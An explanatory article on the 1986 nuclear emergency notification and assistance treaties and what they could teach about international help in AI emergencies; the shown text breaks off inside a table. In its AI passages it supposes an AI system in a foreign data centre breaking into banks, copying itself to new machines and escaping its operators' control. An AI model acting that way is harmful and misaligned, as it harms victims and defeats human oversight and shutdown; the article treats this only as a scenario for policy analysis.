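# Nuclear emergency assistance between states as a model for AI emergencies

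## Chernobyl, the 1986 treaties and the problem of asking for help

Nuclear emergency assistance is the help that one state gives another when radiation threatens people there and the local authorities lack the experts, instruments or hospital beds to cope. Since 1987 a treaty has governed it, the Convention on Assistance in the Case of a Nuclear Accident or Radiological Emergency, known for short as the Assistance Convention. It sets out how a state asks for help, who directs the foreign helpers and what legal protection they get. Requests are passed on by the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA), an intergovernmental organisation based in Vienna and founded in 1957. The IAEA also promotes the civil use of nuclear energy and inspects nuclear material to check that states do not divert it to weapons.

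Some emergencies exceed what a state can manage alone. When the IAEA sent governments a questionnaire in 1982, 44 of 56 countries indicated that they might not be adequately prepared for a major radiation accident and might need outside help. But under international law, one state's officials may not act on another's territory without its consent, even to help, with narrow exceptions such as a mandate from the UN Security Council. The affected government therefore has to ask for help or accept an offer, and the two sides then have to agree quickly on who is in charge, who pays and who is liable for any damage.

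A government facing a dangerous artificial intelligence (AI) system could likewise have full legal authority over the machines but no staff who know what to do about them.

### Five months in 1986

On 26 April 1986 a reactor exploded at the Chernobyl power plant in Soviet Ukraine. The Soviet government told its neighbours nothing for two days. Workers at a Swedish power plant detected the fallout on 28 April, and Moscow confirmed the accident that evening.

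Governments moved fast after that. On 21 May the IAEA's Board of Governors, the smaller group of member states that steers the organisation between its annual conferences, decided to convene experts to draft two agreements, one on early warning and one on assistance. According to the Board's report, *Measures to Strengthen International Co-operation in Nuclear Safety and Radiological Protection* (1986), experts from 62 states and representatives of ten international organisations met in Vienna from 21 July to 15 August, chaired by a Dutch ambassador. They agreed both texts by consensus, though some recorded reservations about particular provisions. A special session of the General Conference, in which every IAEA member has a seat, adopted the treaties on 26 September, five months after the explosion.

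The Convention on Early Notification of a Nuclear Accident deals with the Soviet silence. The text in the Centre for International Law's *1986 Convention on Early Notification of a Nuclear Accident* (1986) requires a state to notify the IAEA and the states at risk "forthwith" of an accident's nature, time and place. The duty applies when an accident releases radioactive material, or probably will, and the release has crossed or may cross a border in a way that "could be of radiological safety significance for another State". The state must then promptly provide the presumed cause, the quantity and make-up of the release, the weather forecast, monitoring results and the protective measures taken or planned. The treaty covers reactors "wherever located", fuel plants, waste stores, transport, radioactive sources in industry and medicine, and power sources in spacecraft. The list omits nuclear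 weapons, though states may report accidents it doesn't cover. States have no duty to report an accident whose effects stay inside one country. The treaty also appoints no outsider to decide whether an accident meets the threshold, so in the first hours that judgement falls to the government with the most reason to play the accident down.

The Assistance Convention covers the help that follows a warning, and its central provision is less strict than the notification treaty's. According to the text reproduced in the Centre for International Law's *1986 Convention on Assistance in the Case of a Nuclear Accident* (1986), a state in trouble "may call for" help but has no duty to do so. The states it asks must answer promptly but need not agree.

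The idea of using the two nuclear conventions as a model for other technologies dates back to 1986. According to the IAEA's record of the debate, Belgium's delegate told the special session that they could serve as a model for other sectors that threatened the environment, and named the chemical industry.

### Twenty years of drafts

The experts were able to agree rules on liability and immunity among 62 states in less than four weeks, most likely because they already had much of the wording.

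The earliest part of the international system for nuclear emergency assistance dates from 1963. That year, according to the chronology in the IAEA's *Prepared to Respond*, the agency issued WP.35, a document based on member states' reports of the radiological help they might provide if another state asked. WP.35 did not oblige any state to help, but it was the precursor of the Response and Assistance Network (RANET), the register of teams that the IAEA keeps today.

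In October 1963, four Nordic states and the IAEA concluded the *Nordic Mutual Emergency Assistance Agreement in Connection with Radiation Accidents*. Two of its rules have lasted. The requesting state directs the helpers while they are on its territory. It also bears "all risks and claims" connected with the help, except that it need not shield individuals who cause damage by wilful misconduct or gross negligence. The 1986 assistance treaty spread this second rule around the world.

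The IAEA immediately sought a worldwide agreement. Its Director General drafted a text that any member could join and asked governments for comments. *Emergency Assistance in the Event of Radiation Accidents*, an IAEA memorandum of September 1965, summarises the replies. Fifteen states favoured a worldwide treaty, and six preferred something else, such as bilateral agreements or a code. The main disagreements concerned liability and "privileges and immunities", the exemptions from the host's courts, taxes and powers of seizure that protect helpers and their equipment. One state wanted the IAEA to have no coordinating role and to help only as any other assisting party would. A year later, the IAEA (1966) told its members that the Board was still deliberating and hoped to finish before the 1967 conference. No worldwide treaty emerged until after Chernobyl.

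Interest in mutual assistance revived after the partial meltdown at Three Mile Island in Pennsylvania in 1979. The IAEA published a document on the subject in 1980, and in February 1982 its Board asked for a group of experts to study it again. A second group, with participants from 22 member states, wrote a set of model terms in April 1983. The IAEA published them in January 1984 as *Guidelines for Mutual Emergency Assistance Arrangements in Connection with a Nuclear Accident* (INFCIRC/310). The guidelines were meant to serve either as the basis for a standing agreement between neighbouring states or as terms that two governments without an agreement could adopt during an emergency. Using them did not commit any state to request, accept, offer or provide assistance.

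A technical annex to the guidelines warns that outside help is likely to be scarce in the early phase of an accident, which the experts put at anything from hours to two days. A state therefore needs some capacity of its own for that period, and this applies well beyond reactors. The help foreigners can supply early on is advice over "telecommunication links", to help diagnose the problem and choose a remedy. The experts also foresaw that a state willing to help might be unable to say exactly what it could offer without knowing the situation in detail. They suggested that it might then have to ask the requesting state to accept a small advance party of specialists, who would help assess the scale of the problem and the kind of help required.

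A companion document, the IAEA's *Guidelines on Reportable Events, Integrated Planning and Information Exchange* (1985), or INFCIRC/321, did the same for early warning. Its test for a reportable event, a release that may cross a border and could matter for radiological safety, is almost the same as the notification treaty's.

The debt of the Assistance Convention to the 1984 guidelines is just as plain. Its preamble mentions them, and a comparison of the two texts shows what the drafters kept:

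- The requesting state has overall direction, while the assisting side names someone who stays in immediate charge of its own team.
- Each state names a contact point and its competent authorities, the national bodies authorised to make and receive requests and to accept offers.
- The requesting state handles claims that third parties bring against the helpers, and holds the helpers harmless.
- Equipment comes in free of tax and safe from seizure, and the host decontaminates it on request, as far as it can, before sending it home.
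- Either side can ask at any time to end the operation.

The treaty also differs substantially from the guidelines. Under the guidelines, the requesting state paid unless the two sides agreed otherwise, whereas the treaty begins with the possibility of free help and requires helpers to consider the needs of developing countries. The guidelines promised personnel only the "necessary" privileges and immunities, while the treaty adds immunity from arrest and prosecution for acts in the course of their duties. The treaty also obliges parties, as guidelines could not, to tell the IAEA which experts and equipment they could make available, within the limits of their capabilities.

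The Assistance Convention also lets a state declare, when it joins, that it is not bound by the detailed rules on immunity or by those on claims and compensation. These are the two subjects that had divided governments in 1965. The 1986 negotiators seem to have reached consensus partly by leaving that disagreement unresolved and letting each state opt out.

### Who has joined

The notification treaty came into force on 27 October 1986, a month after the first three states consented to it (IAEA, *Convention on Early Notification of a Nuclear Accident*, 1986). Several governments announced on signing that they were willing to apply the treaties provisionally, before they came into force (IAEA, *Arrangements for Provisional Implementation of the Conventions Adopted at the Special Session*, 1986).

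The Assistance Convention did not come into force until 26 February 1987. The dates in the Dutch government's Treaty Database entry, *Convention on assistance in the case of a nuclear accident*, show that it came into force first for Norway, Ukraine, Belarus and the Soviet Union, where the accident had just happened. Ukraine and Belarus were Soviet republics but had their own seats at the United Nations and joined separately. Canada did not ratify until 2002, Denmark until 2008, and Zimbabwe, which had signed on the opening day, until 2021. Six signatories, including North Korea and Sudan, never ratified.

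By mid-2026 the Assistance Convention had 131 parties, according to the OECD Nuclear Energy Agency's *Convention on Assistance in the Case of a Nuclear Accident*. Four are international organisations: the European Atomic Energy Community, the Food and Agriculture Organization, the World Health Organization and the World Meteorological Organization. The other 127 are states, most recently Uzbekistan and Kyrgyzstan, which joined in 2025. About a third of the UN's members are not parties.

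Only 31 of the 127 states in the nuclear assistance treaty have a nuclear power plant in operation, according to the NEA. The other 96 still had reason to join, because fallout could reach them from a neighbour and the treaty covers much more than reactors.

### Nuclear accidents and radiological emergencies

The Assistance Convention applies to "a nuclear accident or radiological emergency" and defines neither term. In ordinary usage a nuclear accident happens at a reactor or another plant that handles nuclear fuel, where the danger comes from a chain reaction or from the highly radioactive material that one leaves behind. A radiological emergency needs no such plant. It arises whenever a radioactive source threatens to expose people to harmful doses, and such sources are common: hospitals use them to treat cancer, and factories use them to inspect welds. (The notification treaty draws the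 line elsewhere. It counts an accident with a medical source as a "nuclear accident" too, provided the radiation may cross a border.)

The standard example of a radiological emergency is the accident in the Brazilian city of Goiânia in September 1987, less than seven months after the Assistance Convention took effect. Scavengers broke open a radiotherapy machine from an abandoned clinic, and people passed the glowing caesium from inside it among family and friends. Four of them died. No reactor was involved, and the authorities did not know about the accident for some time.

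Most nuclear emergency assistance deals with small emergencies. The IAEA's *Experts Assess Implementation of International Conventions on Nuclear Emergency Response* notes that accidents at power plants are very rare, and that cases such as workers accidentally exposed to an industrial or medical source are far more common. RANET has mobilised for several of these over the past decade. Any judgement of how well the nuclear arrangement works therefore rests mostly on small, contained cases, and much less on disasters like Chernobyl, which prompted it.

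### AI emergencies

An AI emergency is a situation in which an AI system causes or threatens serious harm, through malfunction, misuse or loss of human control, and someone has to act promptly. Malfunction is the familiar case, as when software that balances a power grid starts making bad decisions. In misuse, the system does what its user wants, but the user's aim is harmful, such as breaking into a hospital's network. Loss of control means that the people responsible for a system can no longer direct, correct or shut it down, while it goes on acting in ways they did not intend.

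Suppose a small country hosts a large data centre owned by a foreign company, which rents the computers to customers all over the world. Another government reports that an AI system there is breaking into banks and copying itself to new machines. The small country has every legal power it needs. Its police can enter the building, and its energy minister can have the electricity cut. But nobody in its government can tell which of the thousands of processors are running the system, whether copies have already left the country, or whether cutting the power would destroy the only evidence of where they went. The building may also hold the country's hospital records. The company's engineers might know some of this, but the government can't check what they report.

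A few countries have some of the missing skills in their AI security institutes (sometimes called AI safety institutes), which are government bodies that test advanced AI models and study their risks. The country with the data centre has no such institute, so it would have to borrow experts from a state that has one. It would also have to settle within hours questions that the nuclear states argued over for twenty years, including who directs the visiting experts and who pays for the damage if they wipe the wrong machine.

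## How a state requests help and who directs it

In an AI emergency, the government with the data centre would need to know whom to call, how much it has to explain and whether it would still be in charge once foreign experts arrived. Articles 2 to 6 of the Assistance Convention cover these points for nuclear emergencies, though they leave much for the two governments to settle case by case. Governments have objected to these articles far less than to the rules on immunity and liability in Articles 8 and 10.

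### Making the request

A party that needs help may ask any other party, directly or through the IAEA. It may also ask the IAEA or another intergovernmental organisation for help. The treaty doesn't specify how severe an emergency must be. A government doesn't have to show that it has used up its own resources first, and no outsider judges whether it needs help.

A state can also request help with an emergency that began abroad, since the text published by the Centre for International Law allows a request "whether or not such accident or emergency originates within its territory". A country downwind of a damaged reactor could ask for aircraft to map the fallout on its farmland, even if the country with the reactor had asked for nothing. But it couldn't use the treaty to send a team into the other country to work on the reactor. On the same terms, a state whose banks were under attack from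 an AI system in a foreign data centre could get help defending the banks, but not help reaching the machines running the system.

The requesting state must specify the "scope and type of assistance required" and, where practicable, give the assisting party enough information to judge what it can do. The IAEA's more concrete 1984 guidelines advised a state to ask as soon as it knew it would need outside help. The state was to describe the accident as far as it was understood, what it could already do for itself, and what it might need. Describing its own capabilities matters because a team that expects a working laboratory and doesn't find one may be of little use for the first day.

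A government in an emergency will often be unable to say exactly what help it needs. Under Article 2, if the requesting state can't practicably specify the help, the two sides decide on it together. This provision would probably matter even more in an AI emergency. The data centre's government doesn't know whether it needs someone who can trace network traffic or someone who understands the model itself, and having to choose before asking would delay urgent help.

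Under Article 4, each party's named contact point and a focal point inside the IAEA must be available continuously. Parties must report changes promptly, and the IAEA circulates the details to parties, member states and relevant international organisations. An official who receives a call at any hour can therefore check that the caller has authority to ask on a government's behalf. Each state chooses its own competent authority. El Salvador named its ministry of public health and social security, according to the Dutch government's Treaty Database.

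Article 4 doesn't require a contact point to have the authority to grant help. The contact point can receive a request at once, but a minister may still have to decide whether to send a team. The 1984 guidelines also suggested that contact points agree on a working language if necessary, and that states likely to need each other's help write a joint contingency plan and keep it up to date. The treaty's drafters left out both suggestions, but Article 1 invites parties to make their own bilateral or multilateral arrangements, so two neighbours can still do both.

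### The reply

A party that receives a request must "promptly decide and notify" the requesting state whether it is in a position to help, and the scope and terms of any help. According to the IAEA's summary of the treaty, each state that receives a request makes that decision itself.

The treaty doesn't require a state to give reasons for refusing to help, and it gives nobody the job of checking them, although the phrase "in a position to" might suggest that a state with idle experts has no grounds for refusing. A government could refuse because it wants to keep its experts at home, because it distrusts the government that is asking, or because it thinks the job is too dangerous.

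The treaty does not say how many hours or days "promptly" means, so it sets no deadline for a reply or for the arrival of help. This is a serious gap, because the 1984 guidelines estimate that the early phase of a nuclear accident lasts two days at most. A reply could be quick by diplomatic standards and still come after the period when it would have helped most.

There are fairly good reasons not to impose a duty to help, though. In a large accident, the states with the best teams may be downwind themselves. Governments would probably also list far fewer experts and instruments with the IAEA if listing them meant having to send them.

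A state that agrees to help may also set conditions. When the United States joined the convention, for example, it declared that it expects repayment unless it explicitly says otherwise or waives repayment. The first reply to a request is therefore often best understood as an offer, which the requesting state must accept, turn down or negotiate while the emergency continues.

### What the IAEA does

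The IAEA has a firmer duty than any of the states, because the treaty requires it to respond. It must make available the resources it has set aside for the purpose, and promptly pass the request to states and organisations that, as far as it knows, may have what the requesting state needs. A small country therefore doesn't need to know which foreign hospital can treat radiation burns. The IAEA also coordinates the international help, but only if the requesting state wants it to. That condition partly satisfies both sides of the 1965 argument over the agency's role.

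This part of the treaty also covers some states that never joined it. Under Article 2(6), as printed in the United Nations Treaty Series (1987), the IAEA must respond to "a requesting State Party's or a Member State's request". Any member of the IAEA can therefore have its request assessed and forwarded. But only a party can make a request under the treaty's main provision, so the states that receive the forwarded message seem to have no treaty duty to answer it promptly. A state outside the treaty has also not promised foreign helpers immunity or protection from lawsuits. It would have to negotiate those terms during the emergency, causing the delay the treaty was meant to avoid.

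Article 5 lists the IAEA's other functions. Most are carried out when there is no emergency, such as helping a state write emergency plans and legislation, designing training programmes, or studying whether a radiation monitoring system is feasible. Two matter once an emergency has begun. The IAEA can provide resources for an initial assessment to a state that asks for assistance, and it can offer its "good offices", which means helping governments talk to each other without deciding anything for them.

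The initial assessment helps a government that can't say what it needs. According to the IAEA's *International assistance*, the agency currently becomes the focal point for international help once it receives an official request. Its Incident and Emergency Centre assesses the request and gives the state initial advice, and the agency may then quickly send a fact-finding mission. This all depends on the IAEA's own resources and what other states will lend it, and the treaty calls only for the agency's "best endeavours" in supporting cooperation. Still, a body that can identify which experts and instruments a state needs is useful even if it has few of its own.

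### Who directs the team

Article 3 splits control of the operation between the two sides. Unless they agree otherwise, the requesting state is responsible, within its territory, for the "overall direction, control, co-ordination and supervision of the assistance". After consulting the requesting state, the assisting side names a team leader, who keeps "immediate operational supervision" of the team's members and equipment and exercises it in cooperation with the local authorities.

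The treaty defines neither expression. On a natural reading, the requesting state decides what the team does, where and in what order, while the team's leader decides how its members do it and what risks they take. For example, a ministry can send the team to the hospital before the scrapyard, but the leader decides who goes into the scrapyard and for how long.

The drafters used "shall" for the requesting state's overall responsibility but the weaker "should" for everything about the team's leader. The 1984 guidelines had the leader keep "immediate authority and operational control", which the treaty reduced to "supervision". The IAEA's *EPR-RANET 2013* (2013), the manual for its network of registered teams, records that the 2010 edition added the responsibilities and duties of an Assistance Mission Leader. The two sides can also agree on the leadership of a particular operation in its Assistance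 Action Plan, which sets out tasks, costs and logistics.

The requesting state has obligations as well as authority. It must provide local facilities and services "to the extent of its capabilities". It must also protect the people and equipment that come in, and the treaty doesn't limit this duty to what the state is capable of, so it applies even to a government in chaos. Equipment still belongs to whoever brought it, and the requesting state must ensure its return.

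Who directs the assistance depends on where the work happens. If a state asks another to take in injured people for treatment or to house people temporarily, the assisting state coordinates that help on its own soil. The treaty has no matching rule for experts who send advice from their own laboratories abroad. The requesting state's authority over the assistance applies "within its territory", which does not cover an analyst in another country. This gap is small in a radiation emergency, because someone on site still has to carry out the advice. In an AI emergency, an expert abroad might run commands directly on the requesting state's machines, and then it would matter a lot who was supervising.

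### When the two sides disagree

Suppose thieves break open a radiotherapy machine in a capital city and its radioactive source ends up in a scrapyard beside a market. The government asks for help, and a foreign team of eight arrives with a remote-controlled arm. A crowd is gathering, so the interior minister wants the source removed by nightfall. The team's leader refuses because a shielded container won't arrive until tomorrow, and moving the source without it would expose the crew to too much radiation.

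The minister can decide that the source should leave tonight, because that is a matter of overall direction. But the leader is in charge of the eight technicians, so the minister can't order them to carry it. The minister also can't take the arm, because Article 8 protects the team's equipment from seizure (unless the country opted out of that rule). The leader can't stop the minister from sending in the city's own firefighters, and can't close the market, which only the local police can do.

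The treaty has no rule for settling this disagreement, so the arrangement relies on each side needing the other. The minister would probably give way, or move the crowd instead of the source, since the government asked for the team because nobody in the city knew how to do the job.

If neither gives way, either state may consult the other and then ask in writing to end the operation under Article 11. Both have this right because the operation depends on their consent, and neither was obliged to take part. Without it, the requesting state would take a much bigger risk by asking for help, and the assisting state would hesitate to send anyone.

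Once either side has made that request, the two must consult on how to end the work properly. The treaty sets no notice period. The 1984 guidelines are more explicit about the purpose of consulting: the sides should conclude "any operations in progress" and make it easier for the team to withdraw. If the team left with the source half out of its casing, the city would be worse off than before the team came.

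### The case for and against host direction

Sovereignty is the most obvious argument for leaving overall direction with the requesting state, the host. Evacuating a district or closing a road is an exercise of public power, and residents can hold their own government accountable for it in a way they can't hold a visiting expert. Peter D. Cameron thought, in a 1988 journal article, that the two Chernobyl treaties underlined states' determination to keep national control over nuclear matters. The host also takes responsibility for most claims arising from the operation under Article 10, and it would be odd to make a government answer for damage done under someone else's orders.

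Local knowledge is another reason for the host to direct foreign help. Its officials know which hospital has a working generator and which bridge will carry a heavy lorry. According to the 1984 guidelines, foreign help works best when the host has written it into its national emergency plan and tests the plan periodically, and a foreign commander would probably not know that plan. If several countries send teams, someone also has to coordinate them, and the host is the one government that deals with all of them.

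Probably the strongest argument for host direction is that it makes governments more willing to ask for help. Since no government has to request help, anything that makes a request more frightening will mean fewer requests, or later ones. A health minister who expects foreigners to take over will be tempted to wait and see whether things improve. The treaty's text can't show how strong this effect is, but the declarations that governments made on joining are consistent with it. Egypt attached its own readings to Articles 5 and 7, and Saudi Arabia limited its duties under Article 9, although the treaty offers no opt-out from any of these. In the declarations in the Treaty Database, no government objected to Article 3, which provides for host direction. Governments are evidently comfortable with host direction, though that is weak evidence that it works well in an emergency.

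The main objection to this rule is that it gives overall direction to a government that has just admitted it can't cope. This is less of a problem when the state needs only equipment, but if it lacks expertise, its officials will be choosing between options they don't understand. The words "unless otherwise agreed" let the requesting state hand part of the operation to the assisting teams. But an overwhelmed government will struggle to negotiate that at the start of an emergency, so it would do better to agree on it beforehand, in one of the standing arrangements that Article 1 encourages.

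A host may also have something to hide if its own officials caused the accident or are understating it to neighbouring states, as the Soviet government did in 1986. Its overall direction of the assistance lets it keep a team away from the worst-affected building, or ask the team to treat patients but take no samples. The treaty gives the team no right of access. Neighbouring states have no say in directing the work, even if the fallout is heading for them.

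For a state that wants to act against a danger on its territory and lacks the means, the case for host direction seems clearly stronger. A government of that kind has every reason to listen to the experts it sent for, and it can delegate. The worry about concealment is mostly a worry about a different sort of government, which would often not ask in the first place. (It does apply to a state that asks for help with the visible half of a problem.)

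An overwhelmed host is a harder problem, and AI would make it worse. In a scrapyard, the line between what a team should do and how it should do it is fairly clear, and a minister can quickly understand the choice. In the data centre, the choice between isolating the machines and cutting their power may decide whether copies of the system survive elsewhere and whether hospitals lose their records. That decision plainly belongs to the government, but it depends on a technical judgement that perhaps only the visiting team can make and may not have time to explain. The government could then end up approving whatever the team recommends, even though it is formally in charge.

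### Confidentiality and public statements

Foreign teams see things that a government would rather keep private. Under Article 6, both sides must protect any confidential information they learn through the assistance and use it "exclusively for the purpose of the assistance agreed upon". The treaty doesn't define confidential information, but the 1984 guidelines gave examples: commercial, proprietary and diplomatic information, and physical protection information, meaning details of how a site guards its nuclear material.

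The guidelines also allowed "appropriate regulatory use" of what a helper had learned, an exception that the treaty lacks. If a visiting engineer found that a valve had failed because of a hidden design fault, and reactors in the engineer's own country used the same valve, the guidelines would allow the engineer to tell the regulator at home. Under a strict reading of Article 6, the engineer would first need the host's agreement if the host regarded the fault as confidential.

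This would be a bad rule to copy for AI. Copies of one model can run in many countries at once, so whatever allowed one copy to escape control is likely to be present in the others. Helpers who could use their findings only for the operation they were assisting would be unable to warn anyone else.

The treaty is looser about public statements. The assisting party must "make every effort to coordinate" with the requesting state before it releases information about the help it gave. The 1984 guidelines were stricter, advising helpers not to release anything without coordination, though they accepted that a government might have to report to its own parliament. The treaty's wording doesn't give the requesting state a veto. An assisting state that had tried and failed to agree on a statement could apparently publish one anyway, as long as it left out confidential material. A host that wanted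 to play down an accident would have to take that into account. The requesting state has no matching duty to consult its helpers before making its own announcements.

### Settling disputes

Under Article 13, parties to a dispute over the treaty's meaning or application first consult each other. If they haven't settled it within a year, any of them may take it to arbitration or to the International Court of Justice, the UN's court for disputes between states. If the dispute goes to arbitration and the parties can't agree within six months on how to organise it, any of them may ask the court's president or the UN Secretary-General to appoint the arbitrators.

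States can opt out of the binding procedures. The Treaty Database lists declarations against them by 36 parties, more than a quarter of the total, including the United States, Russia, China, France and India. The United Kingdom is the only permanent member of the UN Security Council that has not made such a declaration. Several states that opted out, including Russia, specified that a dispute may go to arbitration or to the court only if every party to the dispute agrees in that case.

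The opt-outs make little difference during an emergency, because the procedure starts with a year of talks. It could eventually settle who should have paid for a ruined helicopter, but if the minister and the team's leader disagree about what to do with the source before dark, the only remedy that works in time is the right to stop.

### No way in without a request

A government whose accident is endangering its neighbours must warn them, but the Assistance Convention does not require it to request help or accept any offer. Other states may offer help, and Article 4 requires each party to name someone with authority to accept such offers. The IAEA may also offer its good offices without being asked. But the duty to reply promptly applies only to requests, so a government can leave an offer unanswered indefinitely.

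The treaty also gives no one the power to enter a state uninvited. Its rules on foreign personnel all assume that the receiving state has requested help. Article 8 grants immunity from arrest only to people whose names the requesting state has received and accepted. A team that crossed the border without an invitation would have no protection under the treaty, and the local police could arrest its members.

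## Immunity, liability and costs for foreign responders

A government doesn't have to send a team when another state asks for help, and the legal risks can give it good reason to decline. For example, a foreign doctor might amputate a burned hand that the patient's family believes a local surgeon could have saved. Without legal protection, a prosecutor could charge the doctor, a judge could take away the doctor's passport until the trial, and the family could ask a court to hold the team's instruments as security for their claim. Radiation responders also face a risk that earthquake rescuers don't, because some cancers appear decades after exposure and a claim might arrive long after the team has gone home.

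Articles 7 to 10 of the Assistance Convention deal with these risks, mostly by moving them to the requesting state.

### Immunity for people and equipment

Under Article 8 of the Assistance Convention (text published by the Centre for International Law), the requesting state must give the team's members immunity from "arrest, detention and legal process" for anything they do or fail to do in performing their duties. The immunity covers criminal, civil and administrative cases, so a local prosecutor couldn't charge a doctor on the team, and a patient's family couldn't sue the doctor in the local courts. The lawyer Berthold Moser wrote in a 1989 commentary, reprinted by the OECD Nuclear Energy Agency (2019), that the immunity is meant to let helpers arrive as quickly as possible and work unhindered.

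The immunity covers only acts that are part of the job. If the doctor starts a fight in a hotel bar, the police can arrest the doctor. A traffic accident between the hotel and the hospital is harder to classify, and the treaty doesn't specify who decides, so a local judge probably would. The immunity also applies only in the country receiving help. The doctor's own country can still prosecute, and the family can still try to sue there.

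The host must first accept each helper by name, which lets a government keep out someone it distrusts but adds paperwork during an emergency. A replacement who arrives on the third day has no immunity from arrest until the host accepts them. Contractors qualify if they act on the assisting state's behalf, so a private firm's specialist can have the same protection as a civil servant.

The host doesn't have to grant immunity to its own nationals or permanent residents, even if they come with the foreign team. An engineer who emigrated twenty years ago but kept the old passport may therefore be the only team member the police can legally arrest. That engineer may also be the team's most useful member, because they speak the language and know the local officials.

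The team's equipment is immune from seizure, government requisition and attachment (a court freezing property as security for a claim). Moser reads this as a ban on searches too, but the text doesn't mention searches, so a customs officer could argue that looking through the files on a laptop is allowed.

Helpers pay no tax on their assistance work, and their equipment comes in free of duty. They still pay taxes included in ordinary prices, such as value-added tax. The IAEA's *Response and Assistance Network* (2018), a later edition of the agency's RANET manual, includes the ATA Carnet as a backup for when a host doesn't grant the customs exemption. The carnet is a customs document that lets goods enter 86 countries and territories free of duty if they leave again within twelve months.

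Everyone who has immunity must still respect the host's laws and keep out of its domestic affairs. If a helper doesn't, the host can complain to the assisting state, ask for a replacement or end the operation, but it can't put the helper on trial for acts done as part of the job.

A team may also have to cross other countries on its way. Under Article 9, if either side asks, every other party must "seek to facilitate" the transit of people and equipment, provided it has had proper notice. This is a weak obligation, because a state only has to try. Transit countries don't owe the team any immunity, because Article 8 binds only the requesting state. If police at a stopover airport held a technician over a radioactive calibration source in the luggage, the technician would have to rely on diplomats. Saudi Arabia has declared that it need not help with transit for countries with which it has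 no diplomatic relations.

### Paying for the help

Article 7 lets the assisting state offer its help free of charge. In deciding whether to do so, it must consider the nature of the emergency, the place where the emergency began, the needs of developing countries, the particular needs of countries without nuclear facilities, and any other relevant factors. The treaty contains no explanation of why the place of origin matters, but presumably a country that receives a neighbour's fallout has a better case for free help than the country whose reactor released it.

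Article 7 says that an assisting state "may offer" help without charge. This leaves the choice to that state, and the treaty sets no default for governments that have not discussed money. Moser seems to read too much into the text in treating free help as the basic principle and repayment as an exception that the two sides can agree on. The American declaration on repayment supplies a default for American help. For all other help, the IAEA's manual advises states to work out their financial terms in advance and include them in the offer.

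If the help isn't free, the requesting state must repay what the assisting state spent on people and organisations working for it, as well as its other expenses. The treaty doesn't itemise these, but the IAEA's 1984 guidelines listed salaries, subsistence, travel, transport, insurance, equipment and materials, as long as the costs were reasonable. The guidelines also suggested that the assisting state might waive the salaries of its government staff and any costs within its own territory.

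Under the treaty, the host must repay the assisting state promptly and, except for local costs, in freely transferable funds, meaning money that the assisting state can take out of the country. The assisting state may waive or postpone repayment at any time, and must give due consideration to the needs of developing countries when deciding whether to do so. According to the IAEA's manual, the agency may cover the initial cost of mobilising and deploying a mission. If it can't do so in time, states may pay and recover the money later.

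### Paying for the damage

Even free assistance can be expensive for the requesting state, because Article 10 makes it bear most of the cost of damage that helpers cause. Unless the two sides agree otherwise, the requesting state may not sue the assisting state or anyone acting on its behalf. It must handle third-party claims against them and hold them harmless, meaning it pays if they lose. It must also compensate the assisting side for the death or injury of its personnel and for lost or damaged equipment, except consumables. These obligations do not apply if the person who caused the damage did so by wilful misconduct.

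The host is therefore responsible for harm caused by honest mistakes, even very careless ones. The treaty omits the Nordic agreement's exception for gross negligence, though each state may add it for itself.

This rule is hard on a country already in trouble, and it gives helpers less financial reason to be careful. But the host benefits from the help, directs the work and was free to do without it, while the helpers take on danger in somebody else's emergency. The rule seems justified if nobody would come on other terms. The case for it is weaker when the assisting state is also protecting itself, for example because fallout is drifting towards its own cities.

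Article 10 also covers less than the 1984 guidelines. The guidelines would have shielded helpers from liability for damage caused by the accident itself as well as by their work. The treaty covers only damage caused "in the course of providing the assistance". If a patient develops leukaemia ten years later, somebody therefore has to work out whether the original exposure or the treatment caused it.

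The damage must also occur within the host's territory or another area under its jurisdiction or control. If a helper's mistake spreads contamination across the border, farmers there could probably claim against the assisting state without the host having to deal with the claim. Cross-border damage would arise often in AI emergencies, because a data centre's customers can be anywhere in the world.

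### A worked example

In the scrapyard example, the shielded container has arrived and the team of eight starts work on the radioactive source, free of charge. A technician misreads a display, and the remote-controlled arm drops the source, which breaks open. The mistake is careless, but not grossly careless. The dust ruins a local furniture company's warehouse next door and the stock inside, together worth €4 million. A colleague breathes in some of the dust and needs treatment and a pension worth €300,000. The arm, worth €600,000, is too contaminated to recover. The team has also used up €100,000 worth of protective suits and filters.

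| Loss | Amount | Who pays if the host is fully bound by Articles 8 and 10 | Who pays if the host has opted out of both |
|---|---|---|---|
| The company's stock and building | €4 million | The host, as far as the claim is valid | The technician or the assisting state, if the company wins in court |
| The colleague's injury | €300,000 | The host | The assisting state or its insurer |
| The arm | €600,000 | The host | The assisting state or its insurer |
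| Suits and filters | €100,000 | The assisting state | The assisting state |

Under the full text, the host pays up to €4.9 million and the assisting state pays €100,000. The company can't sue the technician in the local courts. It could try the courts of the technician's own country, but the host would have to deal with the claim and cover any judgment. The company would more probably seek compensation from its own government. Any compensation would depend on the host's law, because Article 10 protects helpers but doesn't give victims a claim. The colleague's employer will probably pay for the treatment first, and the assisting state can then recover the money from the host.

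If the host has opted out, the assisting state could lose €5 million on help it gave for free. The company can sue the technician locally and try to sue the assisting state, which would probably plead state immunity, the general rule that one country's courts don't try another country. Many countries make an exception for damage done on their soil. The host government can also sue, for instance over the cost of cleaning the street. The police can detain the technician, and a court can freeze the team's vehicles and detectors.

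According to the IAEA's manual, states are responsible for insuring the people and equipment they send or otherwise assuming the financial liability, and the agency accepts no liability itself.

Even the full text may protect the technician less than it appears to. Under Article 10(4), the host doesn't have to apply these rules "to its nationals or permanent residents". This most likely means local people who work for the foreign team, as in the matching exclusion in Article 8. But a host could also read it as meaning local victims. The furniture company is local, so on that reading the host would not have to protect the technician from the €4 million claim. Moser paraphrases the clause as letting the host decide whether to make the rules binding on its own nationals, which fits either reading. An assisting state would be wise to agree on the meaning with the host in writing before its team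 leaves.

In a reactor accident, other treaties may also protect the helpers. Under the Paris and Vienna conventions on nuclear liability, only the plant's operator is liable for nuclear damage, whether or not it was at fault, and Article 10 does not affect compensation under such treaties. A helper who accidentally made a release worse could then argue that only the operator is liable. But these conventions cover only nuclear installations and the transport of material to and from them, so they would not protect helpers in the scrapyard. They also did not help the victims of Chernobyl. The Soviet Union belonged to neither convention and had no nuclear liability law of its own, as another article in the OECD Nuclear Energy Agency's volume explains.

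### How many states have opted out

Article 8.9 lets a state opt out of all or part of the rules on immunity, and Article 10.5 does the same for the rules on claims. A state can also limit its opt-out on claims to cases of gross negligence. The treaty's term for these opt-outs is "declarations", though lawyers would generally call them reservations. A state can withdraw them at any time.

The declarations in the Dutch government's Treaty Database, as of September 2026, give these totals for the 131 parties:

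| Rules | Opted out in full | Opted out in part | Other limits |
|---|---|---|---|
| Immunities and tax exemptions (Articles 8.2 and 8.3) | 20 | 11 | 3 |
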